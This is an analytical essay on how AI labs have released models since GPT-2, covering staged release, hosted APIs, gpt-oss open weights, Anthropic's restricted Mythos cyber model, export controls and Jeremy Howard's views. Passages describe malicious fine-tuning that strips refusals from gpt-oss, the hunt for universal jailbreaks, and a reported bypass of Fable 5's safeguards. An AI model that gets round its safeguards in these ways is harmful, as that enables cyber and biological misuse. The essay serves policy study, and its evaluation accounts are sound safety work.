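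On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later the Brown students Aaron Gokaslan and Cohen released one. Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Shevlane found that their model generally predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

They had adapted the training code that Zellers's group published with Grover, which saved them much of the work. They also rebuilt the training dataset that OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading their version nearly 500,000 times a month.

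The students' computing costs complicate Howard's other forecast, that organisations without about $100,000 would be shut out. The whole project used $500,000 of computing because they trained ten models, though the first turned out to be the best. Google provided all of it free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to advertise its chips, though it asked the students to release the model quietly. Their normal application had been turned down, and they succeeded through someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. A local newspaper probably could not have got free computing this way.

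Once the students published their weights, neither the newspaper nor a spammer needed to train a model. Salesforce released CTRL in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. OpenAI had withheld the model for almost nine months, but a close substitute was free to download for the last eleven weeks of that period. Shevlane estimates the effective delay at about four to seven months and calls the policy "a partial success".

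The delay gave OpenAI and its partners enough time to run their experiments, and it lasted longer than the technical difficulty alone would explain. But it produced no fix comparable to a software patch. One of OpenAI's policy staff recalled a colleague warning in April that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions, and the work that followed mostly showed how hard it would be to detect generated text.

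### The falling price of a copy

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (January 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated that the original training cost roughly $43,000, close to Howard's figure of $50,000 for a single run. OpenAI had used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour.

Karpathy then trained a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The training took about three hours on one rented eight-GPU machine and cost $73. He attributed the lower cost to better chips, software, training methods and data. The tests don't measure whether a model can write a convincing fake article, so the two models may not be equally useful to a propagandist. But the fall in price is far too large for this to matter much.

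Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), calculates that the cost of making a copy of GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At a steady rate, the cost would have halved in the nine months between OpenAI's announcement and its release of the full model, and dropped below $1,000 after about four years. The actual decline was surely less steady, and making a copy in the early years would also have taken considerable skill.

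On these figures, how long withholding could delay an attacker depended heavily on who the attacker was. A state could afford to train its own model from the first day, so it would be delayed only by the months that training took. A spammer with $1,000 might have had to wait until 2023, but only if everyone who could afford a copy sooner had kept it private. In GPT-2's case, someone published a copy after six months.

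## How AI release norms developed after GPT-2

After 2019, AI labs had to decide whether and how to release models much stronger than GPT-2, and they chose different approaches. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, places the options on a scale. Solaiman was first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face. Her scale runs from fully closed systems, which only their developers can use, to fully open ones, whose developers publish the weights, training data and code. The steps in between, from most to least closed, are staged release, use through a simple interface such as a chat page, use through an API (a connection that lets other people's programs send requests to the model), and downloadable weights.

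The more openly a developer releases a system, the better outsiders can study it and the less the developer can do about misuse. Solaiman found that labs had moved toward closed releases since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, mostly did not. Companies keep models closed partly because they fear misuse and partly to protect them from competitors.

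Howard had judged withholding GPT-2 by how much time it gave people to prepare and how much access it denied to defenders. Ways of releasing a model differ on those two measures.

### Hosted access

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, an option Howard had overlooked in 2019. Customers could send the model text and receive a continuation, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

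The developer of a hosted model decides who may use it and when, usually based on its own tests. Solaiman notes that the developer can also track what users do, which lets it keep collecting evidence after launch, and that it can limit how many requests they make and revoke their access. This partly answers Crootof's point that a lab can never take research back, because a lab that misjudges a hosted model can switch it off.

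Hosting does fairly well on Howard's first measure. The public can see what a model does, while nobody outside the lab can fine-tune the weights to remove its safeguards. But this protection lasts only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Connor Leahy co-founded, soon released the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, though both were far smaller than the full GPT-3.

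Hosting has improved access more for the public than for researchers. A local newspaper that could never spend $100,000 on training can pay for a few thousand requests, which does much to advance the public understanding Howard wanted. The first GPT-3 API allowed only queries, and outsiders had to work out from test results how many parameters its different versions had. A security researcher whose requests look like an attacker's also depends on the developer to make an exception.

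In a staged release, a lab can host a model first and release its weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Solaiman considers limiting downloads to approved people unreliable, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this. She still thinks such limits are worth having as a barrier. But a lab that plans to spend months studying a model between stages should not assume that weights it shares will stay private.

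### Open weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to The Decoder. Anyone could download them immediately, so OpenAI needed all the evidence for its decision to release them beforehand.

Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests. This test reveals little about the risks of a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned a model as an attacker would, a method called malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing but cannot train such a model from scratch. Such an attacker is close to the "Goldilocks zone" in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, where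 publication makes the most difference.

They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into purposely vulnerable systems.

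OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss model reached what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o3, an OpenAI model that the lab had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was roughly level with o3. It did worse than o3 at hacking.

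OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability. An internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it to that level. The second was whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

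The second question relies on the argument about rivals that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude. It also lets risk build up in small steps, as GPT-2's staged release did. The first question protects against this buildup as long as the threshold doesn't change.

Outsiders cannot check whether it does. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not say what they were. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account.

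Even so, the tests were an improvement on 2019, when much of the research on fine-tuned GPT-2 used weights that were already public. They also show that OpenAI held downloadable models to a stricter standard than hosted ones. When it released gpt-oss, it was already hosting ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology.

Open weights give defenders the most access to a model, although large models need expensive hardware. But defenders get no time to prepare before attackers can use the model too. The pre-release tests substitute for that time, because defenders have little to prepare for if a model adds little danger.

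Chinese companies already had strong open models when OpenAI entered the field. The three open models that Wallace and colleagues chose for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all came from China.

Within a year of gpt-oss's release, Howard's argument about defenders had become an industry position. In July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The letter concedes that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Many of the signatories build on open models or sell the chips and servers that run them, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the argument is right.

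Anthropic, an AI lab founded by former OpenAI staff, did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises the company's reply, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

### Defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic therefore gave it to defenders first. The eleven launch partners were the non-profit Linux Foundation and ten large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also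 got access.

Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

The custom of responsible disclosure fits Mythos much better than it fitted GPT-2. Each flaw that Mythos finds is in a product that somebody maintains, and the maintainer can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic followed the custom closely, reporting flaws privately and at first describing only some of those that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which can later prove that the document existed without revealing its contents.

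The fit is still imperfect, because patching a flaw doesn't remove the ability to find the next one. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them now took longer than finding them. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders therefore had specific flaws to fix and a rough deadline, neither of which OpenAI could provide in 2019.

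In June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and an unlocked version of the same model, Mythos 5, to its security partners. In Fable 5, separate programs look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model.

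Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release, but on 9 June it said its own were ready. It had test results to support this. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, and had not found one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short initial test.

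In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can get only a patch or an alert is much less dangerous than one who can steer the model. No such separation was possible with GPT-2, because defenders and propagandists both wanted text from it. The Mythos 5 arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code, since a list of flaws in someone else's would be very useful to an attacker.

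In October, Anthropic opened a programme through which security teams could apply for three levels of access. By November, vetted security and biology organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest version.

Critics quickly brought up GPT-2. InfoQ (2026) reported a Reddit discussion about whether the restriction was marketing, and the blog Six Pixels called "too dangerous to release" a new marketing strategy. The blog post also said OpenAI had described an early language model as a possible "extinction-level moment". If this referred to GPT-2, it was wrong, because OpenAI had warned of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam.

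The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic gained attention and planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out. But it is easier to test than it was in 2019. The maintainers of OpenBSD and other projects patched flaws the model had found, which they would be unlikely to have done for a publicity stunt. Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare.

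The objection that restriction favours large firms is harder to dismiss. Starting with them made sense because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software affects a huge number of people, and an automatic update can reach most of them. But those updates do not help a hospital that runs its own unusual software. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, it had admitted about 200 organisations. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and in August promised $35 million in credits for similar work, which helps maintainers who could not otherwise pay.

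Defenders got useful time, and patches spread some of the benefit to people without access. Anthropic's choice of partners determined whether an organisation could defend software that nobody else was patching.

### Shared norms and laws

OpenAI had hoped in 2019 to start a discussion about publication norms. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, took up the subject in a project on responsible publication. Its 2021 recommendations asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and asked conferences to consider those harms during peer review. Solaiman credits the project with enabling debate about release, but in 2023 she still found no common standard and no organization with the standing to set one. Researchers in the field were about evenly split on whether developers are responsible for what others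 do with a public model.

The European Union has since made some of this compulsory through its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk whether or not the weights are open.

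On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

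In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had got around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and said other public models could do the same. This is only Anthropic's account, as the letter did not include the government's evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

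Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 at the end of June, after the government relaxed the controls. Defenders, like everyone else, had been without the model for more than two weeks. If Anthropic is right about the other models, attackers lost little. The order also shows that access to a hosted model depends on the government's permission as well as the developer's, whereas a government could not have recalled an open-weight model like gpt-oss in an evening.

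### Howard's views after 2019

Howard had ended his GPT-2 post undecided, but by July 2023 he had taken a side. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developing the most capable models. Some of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

His main argument begins with the claim that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can never be guaranteed harmless. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public from using the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have access to a full model, as would anyone able to steal it or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it would cost to train another. If AI became extremely powerful, those groups would have power over everyone else. He wanted governments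 to regulate risky uses of AI, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to such places.

Much of this develops his 2019 concern about access. He again cited Wikipedia and open-source software, and again expected many well-meaning people to outdo a smaller number of attackers. He also quoted his GPT-2 post and remarked on how far OpenAI had moved from the humility of the *Malicious Use* report. His worry about zero-days was mostly absent. In 2019 he was reluctant to see a powerful tool released without warning, but in 2023 he said little about how defenders would prepare for a dangerous open model.

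The essay is strongest on concentrated power, a danger that safety tests do not measure. It is less convincing when Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This may be true of a model that stays on a server, but once a developer publishes the weights, a regulator has to find each harmful user separately, possibly in another country and after the damage is done.

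He applied the same view to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He urged lawmakers to regulate systems, meaning models in use, rather than models. He later added that a state legislative committee had said this was the original aim of the bill's definitions. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Neither fast.ai nor Answer.AI, the company Howard co-founded in 2023, signed Microsoft's 2026 letter. The letter was for organisations, so their absence is no sign that he disagreed with it. His own comments that summer went further than the letter. In a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) quoted the day after Fable 5 came out, Howard objected that Anthropic used its best model for AI research while restricting others who wanted to do the same. He argued that anyone who wants to slow AI's improvement of itself should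 bar the leading lab from using its top model for that research and let everyone else use it.

Howard thought this rule would "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. His complaint about unequal power does not depend on the rule. Rather than slow AI research, he wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible."
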